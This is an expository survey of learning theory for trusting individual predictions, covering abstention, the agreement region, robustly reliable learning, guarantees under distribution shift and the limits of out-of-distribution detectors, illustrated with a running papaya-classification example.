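
*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no method with the same guarantee can predict on more inputs. Suppose a method predicts "tasty" at some x outside the agreement region. Some function in the class fits the sample but labels x "not tasty". If that function were the true rule, the method could have seen the same sample, made the same prediction and been wrong. A method that never errs, whichever function in the class is true, must therefore abstain at x.

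The method can decide whether to abstain without listing all the functions that fit. It can add x to the training sample with the label "tasty" and check whether any function in the class fits the enlarged sample, then do the same with "not tasty". If both checks succeed, it abstains. For half-planes, each check amounts to testing whether a line can separate two sets of points, which a computer can do quickly.

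The literature on abstention calls the share of inputs on which a method predicts its "coverage", which is a different quantity from coverage in conformal prediction. It is called the acceptance rate here. For a class of |H| functions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the acceptance rate is at least

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

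With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a class of 1,000 functions has an acceptance rate of at least 98.6%. But the formula contains |H| itself, whereas the union bound on the average error contains only its logarithm. With 16-bit descriptions, there are 65,536 functions and the guaranteed acceptance rate is 9%. At 17 bits, the guarantee is vacuous. The compression bound on the average error stays below 1 for descriptions of up to about 144,000 bits.

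A better proof could not replace |H| in the bound with its logarithm. Suppose there are 500,000 equally likely inputs and each function in the class labels exactly one of them positive. A sample of 50,000 misses the positive input about 90% of the time. All the training labels are then negative and any unseen input could be the positive one, so the method must abstain on at least 90% of inputs. A classifier that always predicts "negative" is wrong on only 0.0002% of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this kind to show that their bound is tight up to constant factors.

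With infinitely many functions, the acceptance rate can be zero even for half-planes. El-Yaniv and Wiener place positive inputs on one arc and negative inputs on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. Between two neighbouring training inputs, the arc bulges beyond the straight segment joining them. A line can therefore cut off a new input there without misclassifying any training example, so the agreement region has probability zero however large the sample is. An ordinary half-plane that fits 50,000 examples would still have a true error of at most about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

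Other distributions are much more favourable. If D is a mixture of finitely many Gaussians, the abstention rate of linear classifiers falls as 1/m, apart from a power of ln m. The exponent grows quickly with the number of input features, so the result is most useful when there are few features.

### Counting abstentions without a distribution

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, assume no distribution over the inputs. An adversary chooses the true rule from the class and then presents inputs one at a time. The learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know" and then see the label. The total number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit. This setting suits reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and its actions affect which inputs it sees next.

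For a finite class H without noise, the learner again keeps all the functions that fit the labels seen so far. It abstains only when two of them disagree, and the label it then observes eliminates at least one, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 groups of patrons could turn up.

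The adversary makes some easy problems impossible. On a continuous softness scale, it can force unlimited abstentions by always asking about the middle of the remaining gap, first 0.55 and then the midpoint of whichever half is left. Other classes can be learned, but only with a very large number of abstentions. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no features to be present, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

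Li and colleagues also assume that the true rule belongs to the class. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) say a major limitation is that the learner must be able to represent its environment without error.

### Corrupted labels and altered inputs

Later work relaxed the assumption of clean labels. The learner in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) outputs a label for a point x and a number b such that any function in the class that labels x differently misclassifies more than b training examples. The label is therefore correct if an adversary has corrupted at most b of them. Suppose the tasty papayas in the sample have softness 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 1.0. A threshold that makes a papaya of softness 0.9 "not tasty" would misclassify four of them, so b is 3 at softness 0.9. At 0.72, such a threshold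 might misclassify only the papaya of softness 0.7, so b is 0.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, consider an adversary who alters the test input instead. Their learner outputs a label and a reliability radius. The label is correct for the original input if the adversary moved that input by less than the radius. In the threshold example, an observed softness of 1.0 has a radius of 0.3, because every papaya whose softness differs from 1.0 by less than 0.3 lies in the agreement region and has the same label. Balcan and colleagues prove that no reliable learner can guarantee a larger radius at any input. They contrast this with certified robustness, which only guarantees that the prediction does not change within some distance. A constant function satisfies that guarantee everywhere, even where its predictions are wrong.

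A user may also want to see why a prediction must be right. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest subset of the training sample that proves the prediction correct. The papaya of softness 0.7 alone proves the label of every softer papaya. For half-planes, if a new papaya lies inside the region enclosed by the tasty training papayas, three of them form a triangle around it and together prove that it is tasty. In d dimensions, d + 1 examples are enough.

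Some classes need much longer proofs. If each function labels exactly one of n inputs positive, proving that one input is positive takes labelled examples of all n − 1 others, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1. Blum and colleagues show that the hollow star number determines the worst-case proof length. This number is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no function in the class fits, but that some function would fit if any one example were removed. Without corrupted labels, the longest proof needed has one example fewer than this number.

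*Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) extends the approach to numerical outcomes. An exact value is rarely certain, so the method outputs the range of values that the remaining functions give at x. For functions with a known Lipschitz constant and clean labels, this range is the intersection of intervals described earlier for distance bounds. So those bounds are a form of reliable learning in which the class is defined by smoothness.

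If up to b labels may be corrupted, the range contains the value at x of every function in the class that fits all but at most b examples. In the earlier example, two training papayas together restricted the score of a new one to between 0.3 and 0.4. If one of their labels might be wrong, and the two labels are compatible, the range widens to between 0 and 0.9.

The range can also have a gap. Blum and Nguyen give an example with Lipschitz constant 1, three training examples and at most one corrupted label. Two examples at distance 1 from x have the values 10 and −10, and a third at distance 10 has the value 0. The first two inputs are at most 2 apart, so their labels cannot both be right, and the third label must be correct. If 10 is right, the value at x lies between 9 and 10, and if −10 is right, it lies between −10 and −9. A prediction of 0, the average of the three labels, is therefore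 certainly wrong. Computing the exact range for n examples takes time of order n² + b⁴, and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory no algorithm can be much faster than n².

### Why large networks leave almost nothing to certify

A new image lies in the agreement region of a network class only if no setting of the weights fits both the training sample and a wrong label for that image. Large networks can usually fit both. Zhang and colleagues' construction uses 102,354 weights to fit any labels on 50,001 CIFAR-10 images (the training set plus one new image). If the class contains all such networks, it can fit the training sample with either a right or a wrong label for any new image, so the agreement region contains only the training images.

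For standard architectures, the evidence is experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted 50,000 random labels almost perfectly, so the same networks could very probably fit 50,000 correct labels and one wrong one.

If a class shatters the training inputs together with x, it contains functions that fit the sample and disagree at x. This capacity to shatter also makes VC bounds vacuous. In the example with two arcs, the agreement region can be empty even when the VC dimension is 3 and the bound on the average error is tight. Certainty about single predictions therefore requires a more restricted class or a more favourable distribution than a low average error does.

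Training finds some functions more readily than others, but this does not enlarge the agreement region. Even if the trained network is right on 99% of new images, other weights fit the same sample and give different predictions. We could keep only the functions that training tends to find, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true rule were one of them, and a network that errs on 1% of images is not the true rule.

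Restricting the class by complexity is more promising. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) extends reliable learning to classes whose functions differ in complexity, as Blum and Nguyen summarise it. In the papaya example, the class could contain every rule along the softness scale, with complexity measured by the number of times a rule's label switches. A rule needs three switches to label softness 0.9 "not tasty", because 0.9 lies between tasty training papayas at 0.85 and 1.0, but only two to label softness 1,000 "not tasty". The certificate at 0.9 therefore holds if the true rule has at most two switches, while the certificate at 1,000 requires a true rule with only one. Unlike the plain threshold assumption, this approach distinguishes an input between training examples from one far outside them.

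A network's complexity could mean the size of its weights or the length of its description. The user would then have to assume a limit on the complexity of the unknown true rule, just as the power function bound requires a limit on the target's norm. Certificates can be wrong if this limit is too low, and a limit that is too high empties the agreement region. Certifying a prediction at x also requires a proof that no network within the limit fits the sample and gives x the other label. A failed search by gradient descent is not a proof, because it may have missed such a network.

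*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) covers the case where the true rule is outside the class. Under a condition on the distribution and the class, a method that abstains on some inputs can make the same predictions as the best function in the class on the rest, including that function's errors. Even this weaker guarantee requires finding the function with the lowest training error, which is computationally hard in general, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate the method with a heuristic.

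### A cutoff chosen on held-out data

In practice, most methods rank inputs by a score instead of checking every function that fits the data. For example, *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on resampled data. It uses derivatives of the loss at the trained weights instead of retraining the model. In the paper's experiments, this score detected inaccurate predictions better than existing tools for auditing a trained model. A small estimated change does not prove a prediction correct, because the resampled models are only a few of the functions that nearly fit the data and can all make the same error.

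Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use any such score to guarantee an average error rate on the inputs the model accepts. Their preferred score is the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. The method accepts an input if its score reaches a cutoff, which is chosen using m held-out labelled examples. For a given cutoff, the method counts the errors among the accepted held-out examples and computes the exact binomial bound on the error rate, as Langford does for a whole model. A binary search over about log₂ m cutoffs seeks one that accepts many inputs while keeping this bound below a target. The method divides δ by the number of cutoffs it tries, so that the bound is valid for all of them.

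The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out set,

P(the network errs on x, given that the method accepts x) ≤ b,

where x is a fresh input from D and b is the bound at the chosen cutoff. If the search succeeds, b is below the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with an error of 6.46% on all images. They set δ = 0.001, chose the cutoff using about 5,000 images, and tested it on another 5,000.

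| Target error | Bound b | Test error on accepted images | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the correct class was among the network's top five classes for at least 98% of accepted images, while accepting almost 60% of all images.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the true rule and allows noisy labels. A poor score reduces the number of accepted inputs but does not invalidate the bound. The memorising classifier errs on every held-out example, so no cutoff passes.

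However, the guarantee is an average over accepted inputs, and it applies only to inputs from D. With a target of 1%, the network could still misclassify every member of a group that makes up 1% of the accepted inputs. The individual certificate for the papaya of softness 1,000 holds whatever distribution the papaya came from, but it depends on the threshold assumption. Conformal prediction, like the held-out cutoff, avoids assumptions about the true rule but gives up certainty at single inputs.

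### How finely held-out data can certify

Separate certificates for smaller groups would be more informative than one average. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how often finite data can provide them. The groups could be types of patient, or the tools an AI agent can call. The user must fix the score, the distribution, the assignment of inputs to groups, and the order in which to try cutoffs before drawing the certification sample.

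A group receives a certificate if the exact binomial bound on its error among accepted inputs is below the limit. A group whose true error is well below the limit can still fail, because its sample may contain too many errors by chance. The table gives the number of accepted examples each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate, with an error limit of 10% and 95% confidence that all the certificates are valid together.

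| Number of groups | True error on accepted inputs | Accepted examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of accepted examples needed per group grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of groups. The margin between the true error and the limit matters far more, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that margin. With fifty groups, a true error of 5% leaves a margin of 5 percentage points and requires 22,500 accepted examples in total, while a true error of 9% leaves a margin of 1 point and requires about 670,000.

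Even with no observed errors, certifying an error below 10% requires 29 accepted examples for a single group and 66 per group for fifty groups. This method therefore cannot certify individual photographs.

Priye and colleagues also study merging groups that are too small. In synthetic tests, a planner given the true error rates raised the share of inputs accepted with a certificate by an average of 15.7 percentage points over merging groups into units of similar size. With estimated error rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points. Using separate data to propose groupings and to choose between them raised it to 6.0 points. Compared with merging groups in random order into units of similar size, the gain was only 2.1 points on average, with a median of zero. Merging also weakens the guarantee, because the certificate for a merged group again covers only the average error rate, and the rate for one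 of its members may be high.

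## What the bounds support when inputs come from a different distribution

Held-out certificates, like the other average bounds, cover only inputs from the distribution that produced the labelled examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise abnormal lungs on scans made before 2019. It may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because no training scan contained them. In this section, D is still the training distribution, and Q is the distribution of the new inputs.

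### When some inputs become more common

Suppose first that the correct label of each input stays the same and only the frequencies of the inputs change. If no set of inputs is more than B times as likely under Q as under D, then this limit also applies to the set on which the model errs, so

L_Q(h) ≤ B · L_D(h).

For example, if a group of inputs rises from 0.5% to 20% of the total, B is 40, and a bound of 0.01 on the true error becomes a bound of 0.4 on the error under the new distribution. With B at 40, the error reaches 0.4 if the model errs on 1% of the original inputs and all of those become 40 times as common.

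The worst case is milder if only the group's share changes, while the mix of inputs within the group and the mix outside it stay the same. In that worst case, the model errs on the whole group, which contributes 0.2 to the error, and the remaining errors contribute about 0.004, for a total of 0.204. The total variation distance between D and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs, gives almost the same figure. The error can rise by at most this distance, which is 0.195 here, so it is at most 0.205.

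Someone who knows the group and its new share can get a tighter bound from held-out data. Of 10,000 held-out examples from D, about 50 belong to the group. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error rates inside and outside the group separately, and weighting the two bounds by 20% and 80% gives a slack of about 0.05 at 95% confidence. If a model errs on 1% of the held-out examples in each part, the bound on its error under Q is about 6% instead of 40%.

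None of this helps with inputs of a kind that never occurs under D. If such inputs make up 10% of Q, no finite B exists, and the total variation distance is at least 0.1, so the bound would still hold if the model erred on all of them. If they make up all of Q, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, however many training examples there were.

If the loss and the network are smooth, a bound can apply even when D and Q do not overlap. Hou and colleagues extend their transport bound to this case by adding a term based on the transport distance between D and Q. The average loss on Q exceeds that on D by at most this distance times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, times the larger of 1 and the network's Lipschitz constant. With a distance of 0.05, a loss constant of 1 and a network constant of 10, the increase is at most 0.5. The distance is between distributions of labelled examples,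 so unlabelled inputs from Q are not enough to measure it.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now has to work for a new user. The new user's e-mails are available, but without labels. For a class H of VC dimension d and m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

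L_Q(h) ≤ L_D(h) + A + 4√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The first term is the ordinary true error, which a held-out set can bound. The second, A, compares the two unlabelled samples. Any two functions in H disagree on some share of the sample from D and some share of the sample from Q, and A is the largest difference between the two shares over all such pairs. A is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. The third term allows for the error in estimating A from finite samples. The last, λ, is the smallest value of L_D(g) + L_Q(g) over all functions g in H.

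The proof compares h with this best joint function g. Under Q, h errs only where g errs or where h and g disagree. Their disagreement rate under Q exceeds their rate under D by at most A, apart from the slack. Under D, they disagree only where one of them errs. Together, these limits bound h's error under Q by L_D(h) + A + λ plus the slack, where λ is the sum of g's errors under D and Q.

Computing λ requires labels from Q. Suppose the papayas on a second island look exactly like those on the first, but every kind that tastes good on the first island tastes bad on the second, and vice versa. The unlabelled samples match, so A is close to 0. Any function with an error of e on the first island has an error of 1 − e on the second, so λ is 1. A visitor who assumed that λ was small would trust a classifier that did well on the first island, even though it would be wrong almost every time on the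 second.

The observable term can also be too large. Suppose softness is uniform between 0 and 1 on the first island and between 0.5 and 1.5 on the second, and the same softness threshold determines taste on both. Thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of the first island's papayas and on none of the second's, so A is about 0.5. The bound therefore exceeds 50%, although a threshold learned from thousands of papayas would classify almost every papaya correctly on either island.

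For large networks, A reaches its maximum of 1 even if both samples come from the same distribution. The construction by Zhang and colleagues can fit any labels on 100,000 CIFAR-10 images with only 202,352 weights. A class that contains such networks therefore has two functions that agree on all 50,000 images from one sample and disagree on all 50,000 from the other. With 50,000 inputs from each distribution, the slack is above 1 once the VC dimension exceeds about 135.

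A is also hard to compute because it requires finding the pair of functions whose disagreements best separate the two samples. Ben-David and colleagues note that this kind of search is intractable for most reasonable classes. They approximate A by training a classifier to tell the samples apart. If training doesn't find the best separation, the estimate of A is too small and the bound may fail.

Ben-David and colleagues also consider a learner that has a few labelled examples from Q and minimises a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight α on the error under Q. This average differs from L_Q(h) by at most 1 − α times the sum of λ and the true value of A, so both matter less as α grows. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

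A small labelled sample from Q can also directly bound a trained model's error on Q. With 300 examples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a slack of 0.07 without using A or λ. Such labels are not always available. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a platform that may label public messages but, for privacy reasons, not the private messages its classifier will also process.

### Abstaining when the test inputs are available

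Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that receives n labelled examples from D and n unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary Q, and that may abstain. They do not bound the distance between D and Q, but they assume that the true rule is the same for both distributions and belongs to a class H of VC dimension d.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a function h that fits the training sample. It then searches H for a function c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of all test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs the algorithm still accepts. If it finds one, it abstains wherever c and h disagree and searches again. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

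The true rule agrees with h on every training input, so it is a candidate for c. When the search stops, h is therefore wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining test inputs, because otherwise the search could still find a suitable c. The method never abstains on a training input and, by a VC argument, seldom abstains on fresh inputs from D.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share 2ε of inputs from Q are both accepted and misclassified, and the method abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from D, where

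ε = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For half-planes, with 50,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the limits are about 15% for errors and 7.5% for abstentions on inputs from D. The error limit is much weaker than the 0.15% that holds when Q equals D, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the rate √(d/n) is unavoidable. The abstention limit still holds in the example with two arcs, where a learner that must never err abstains on everything, because the method tolerates some disagreement among the functions that fit.

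The 15% limit on errors is a share of all inputs from Q, including those on which the method abstains. If it abstains on 90% of them, every prediction it makes could be wrong without violating the theorem. No fixed limit on abstention can hold for every Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs about which the training sample provides no information. However, the abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under D plus the total variation distance between D and Q. When the group's share rises from 0.5% to 20%, this limit is 7.5% + 19.5%, or 27%.

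The unlabelled test inputs are essential for this guarantee. A spammer who finds one image that a detector misclassifies can send it a million times, and a method that fixes where to abstain before receiving the test inputs will be wrong every time. Rejectron uses the whole batch, so it can find a function that disagrees with h on the repeated image. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h chooses the test inputs. However, it covers only the batch as a whole. An image that appears once in 50,000 is too small a share to trigger another round, so Rejectron may accept and misclassify it.

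If the true rule lies outside H and the best function in H errs on a share η of both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below order √η. When η is 1%, this limit is about 10%, ignoring constants. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true rule changes, for example because a new law changes which images are illegal. With the large network classes above, H contains a function that agrees with h on all training images and disagrees on all test images. If Rejectron finds that function, it abstains on the whole batch, even if the distribution has not shifted.

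Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a variant that ignores the labels and can work with any classifier. They trained it on lower-case handwritten letters, then gave it a mixture of lower- and upper-case ones. Most of the letters it abstained on were capitals, and its remaining predictions were highly accurate. They warn against using such methods where abstentions would fall mainly on one group of people. Commercial systems that infer gender from photographs, for instance, were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases, collecting more varied training data is preferable, even at greater expense.

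Balcan and colleagues study how well the certificates of a learner that never makes mistakes transfer to a new distribution. These certificates do not depend on the distribution, so only the share of inputs that receive one can change. Balcan and colleagues bound this share for linear classifiers when both distributions are log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussians, and for smooth decision boundaries when both distributions are smooth.

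### Testing for shift before trusting the model

A user may prefer a single decision about the whole deployment to a decision for each input. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives a framework for this, in which the learner again receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled ones from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner either rejects Q or outputs a function whose error under Q is at most ε. If the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under D, it must accept with at least the same probability. It may reject any other Q, including one on which the function would have had low error.

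The papaya thresholds show one way to build such a test. The visitor's sample left only papayas of softness between 0.4 and 0.7 uncertain, so the test only needs to count the second island's papayas in this gap. If 20 out of 10,000 fall there, the error on that island is at most 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Klivans and colleagues use this method for half-spaces through the origin (half-planes in any number of dimensions), after estimating the direction of the boundary from the training data.

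For other classes, the comparison uses moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. Suppose two polynomials enclose the true rule from below and above, and their average squared difference under D is small. That squared difference is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments of the test inputs match those of D up to a high enough degree, the average is also small under Q. The same reasoning transfers the training error of a fitted polynomial, whose sign gives the predicted label, to Q.

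The table gives the running times for k input coordinates, without constants and minor logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class | Distribution D | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the origin | log-concave, equal spread in all directions | polynomial in k/ε |
| Half-spaces, true rule in the class | Gaussian | k^(log 1/ε) |
| Half-spaces, true rule possibly outside | Gaussian or uniform on ±1 | k^(1/ε²) |
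| Decision trees of size s | uniform on ±1 | k^(log(s/ε)) |

For ε = 0.1, the third running time is already of order k^100. Comparing moments also takes a lot of computation for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which give about 4.7 million moments of degree at most 2 and 3.7 trillion of degree at most 4.

Testing for shift can be far harder than learning. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, known algorithms learn in time of about 2^√k, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee needs time exponential in k. If no function in the class is right on both distributions, the error guarantee becomes a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the unobservable term from the domain-adaptation bound. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ. Comparing inputs cannot reveal whether their labels differ between the two distributions.

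*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms of this type for neural networks. They work for any activation function with a limited slope, provided the tails of D fall off fast enough, and need no assumptions about Q. They run in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units when D is bounded and meets a further condition on its moments. Because the algorithms fit the data with kernel methods, the result applies to target functions that a network can represent and does not certify an image classifier already trained by gradient descent.

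### A bound from the worst disagreement found

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a bound for already trained networks. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network h on inputs from D and disagree with it on inputs from Q. If the critic disagrees with h on 3% of inputs from D and 25% of inputs from Q, its discrepancy is the difference, 22 percentage points.

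The discrepancy between h and the true labelling rule is the increase in the error of h from D to Q. If the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large, the error under Q is at most the error under D plus the critic's discrepancy, up to a slack for finite samples. With an error of 5% under D, the bound in the example would be 27%.

Rosenfeld and Garg's method replaces the maximum over all pairs of functions in Ben-David and colleagues' A with a search around the one network of interest. The critic is a linear classifier on that network's features, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels as easily as a whole network could. Rosenfeld and Garg report non-vacuous bounds across a wide range of benchmarks and say their condition held in practically every case.

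The condition is still an assumption about unseen labels. On the island where tastes are reversed, the error of h rises from 5% to 95%, but the bound stays near 5% because no critic can behave differently on two samples that look the same. The reported success rate is evidence that typical benchmark shifts are not of this kind, but it does not cover shifts chosen by an adversary.

### Novel, wrong, or outside the guarantee

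Someone who asks whether they can trust a model on an unfamiliar input may be asking whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the prediction is wrong, or whether the theorem behind the error bound no longer applies. The table gives cases in which these questions have different answers. Its last column refers to an ordinary bound on the average error under D.

| Case | Input novel? | Prediction wrong? | Guarantee void? |
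|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary error on a fresh input from D | no | yes | no |
| A typed 7 that a classifier of handwritten digits reads correctly | yes | no | yes |
| A scan showing a new disease that the model misses | yes | yes | yes |
| A familiar image after a change in the law that defines its label | no | yes | yes |
| A training input moved by 0.1 in the two-spheres experiment | no | yes | yes |

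In the first case, the error is consistent with the theorem, because a bound of 3% allows errors on up to 3% of inputs. In the second, the theorem does not apply, but the prediction is still correct.

The last case shows why detecting novelty cannot replace a guarantee. The network misclassified all the points that Nagarajan and Kolter moved, but these points have the same distribution as fresh inputs from D, so even a perfect novelty detector would not flag them. The guarantee does not cover them because their positions depend on the training sample. Small adversarial changes to ordinary photographs have a similar effect, although a sufficiently sensitive detector might flag some of them.

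A certificate from the agreement region remains valid for an input as novel as the papaya of softness 1,000. It also remains valid for any input an adversary has altered, provided the correct answer is the true label of the altered input. If the correct answer is the label from before the alteration, the certificate holds only within the reliability radius.

### How well detectors recognise novel inputs

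Most practical methods for detecting such inputs score each input by how novel it seems and flag those above a threshold. Some use the network's largest class probability, assuming the network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Others measure how far an input's features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

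Researchers evaluate detectors on a familiar dataset and a foreign one. They often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, then report the share of foreign inputs it wrongly accepts. If the detector's score carried no information, that share would also be 95%. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random foreign input as more novel than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

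In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared their method with 21 others using the set-up of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Their method records which activation levels are common for each unit on the training data, then scores a new input by how common its activation levels are. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution images that five of the methods wrongly accepted for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

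| Method | MNIST digits | House numbers | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation coverage | 22.0 | 24.4 | 40.7 | 73.6 | 40.1 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 48.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 52.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| Correlations between features (Gram) | 53.5 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 94.7 | 64.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance over several layers | 2.8 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 96.6 | 66.7 |

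One method is nearly perfect on handwritten digits but no better than chance on photographs of places. Liu and colleagues' method has the lowest average miss rate, but it misses more of the place photographs than two of the other methods do. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset, its average miss rate falls to 18.3%, again the lowest. These averages can't tell someone how many foreign inputs a detector will miss unless they know which kind will arrive.

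*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not solve this problem. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. Low confidence means that the network does not strongly predict any one of its known labels, and features far from those of the training data mean that it represents the input unusually, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution.

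In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. To test how much information the features contain, a linear classifier was then trained directly on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a hard set of unseen classes was below 0.95.

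Even when the features contain the information needed to detect foreign inputs, a detector may have no way to identify which features to use. Using the foreign data to select the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

Networks can assign low confidence to inputs from the training distribution and high confidence to inputs from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks classify them with low confidence even though they resemble the training data. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, detectors based on such scores wrongly accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution inputs on average.

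Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model from 2020, after training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On two other datasets of sentence pairs, confidence scores wrongly accepted more than 95% and 92% of the inputs, which is about as bad as chance. One of these datasets has the same task and three labels, so many of the confident predictions there may have been correct. BART is also too small and old to be a good guide to current language models.

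Several common remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on images from outside its classes improved the detection of most unseen classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images from its own classes. Adding an extra class for "anything else" works if the outside examples used in training resemble the ones the network later receives. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice.

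Estimating the probability density of the training inputs is not enough to tell whether an input is evidence of a shift, because that also depends on the other distribution, about which the training data contain no information. Suppose the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 2 and −2 have the same density. If the shifted inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the density at 2 is about 7.4 times as high under the shifted distribution as under the training distribution, whereas the density at −2 is about 400 times lower.

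Li and colleagues argue persuasively about the question they pose, but it is often not the user's question either. If a detector flags a photograph of several objects, it is wrong about the photograph's origin, but the warning may still be useful because the label is ambiguous. Flagging a clear cartoon of a cat is correct but doesn't help the user if the network recognises the cat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, users may prefer a model that copes with the change to one that flags it.

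Held-out inputs from D can be used to bound how often a detector of out-of-distribution inputs raises a false alarm, with a slack of about 0.012 for 10,000 inputs. There is no similar bound on the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector misses, because there are no data from their distribution.

### Ambiguity identification

Safety researchers asked for such warnings before most of these detectors existed. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and others, included robustness to changes of distribution as one of its problems. The same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor and others, proposed the problem of inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is a system that detects when the training data leave the classification of a new input highly underdetermined and notifies its users, who can then supply the missing information.

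The requested ability differs from detecting novelty. Suppose every tasty papaya in the training sample was soft and orange, and every bad one was hard and green. The rules "tasty if soft" and "tasty if orange" both fit the sample. If all of the first island's papayas are one of these two kinds, both rules also have a held-out error of 0, and more data from D cannot separate them. On an island of soft green papayas, exactly one of the rules is right about each papaya. A system with the requested ability would ask about the first soft green papaya, even though its softness and colour are both familiar.

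Methods based on the agreement region do this directly by abstaining exactly where two rules that fit the sample disagree. If the class contained only the two rules above, such a method would need the label of just one soft green papaya to classify all the others. If the class could fit any labels, the method would abstain on every new papaya. A useful class has to contain the true rule and still be small enough to leave some inputs unambiguous, and nobody knows how to specify such a class for photographs or text.

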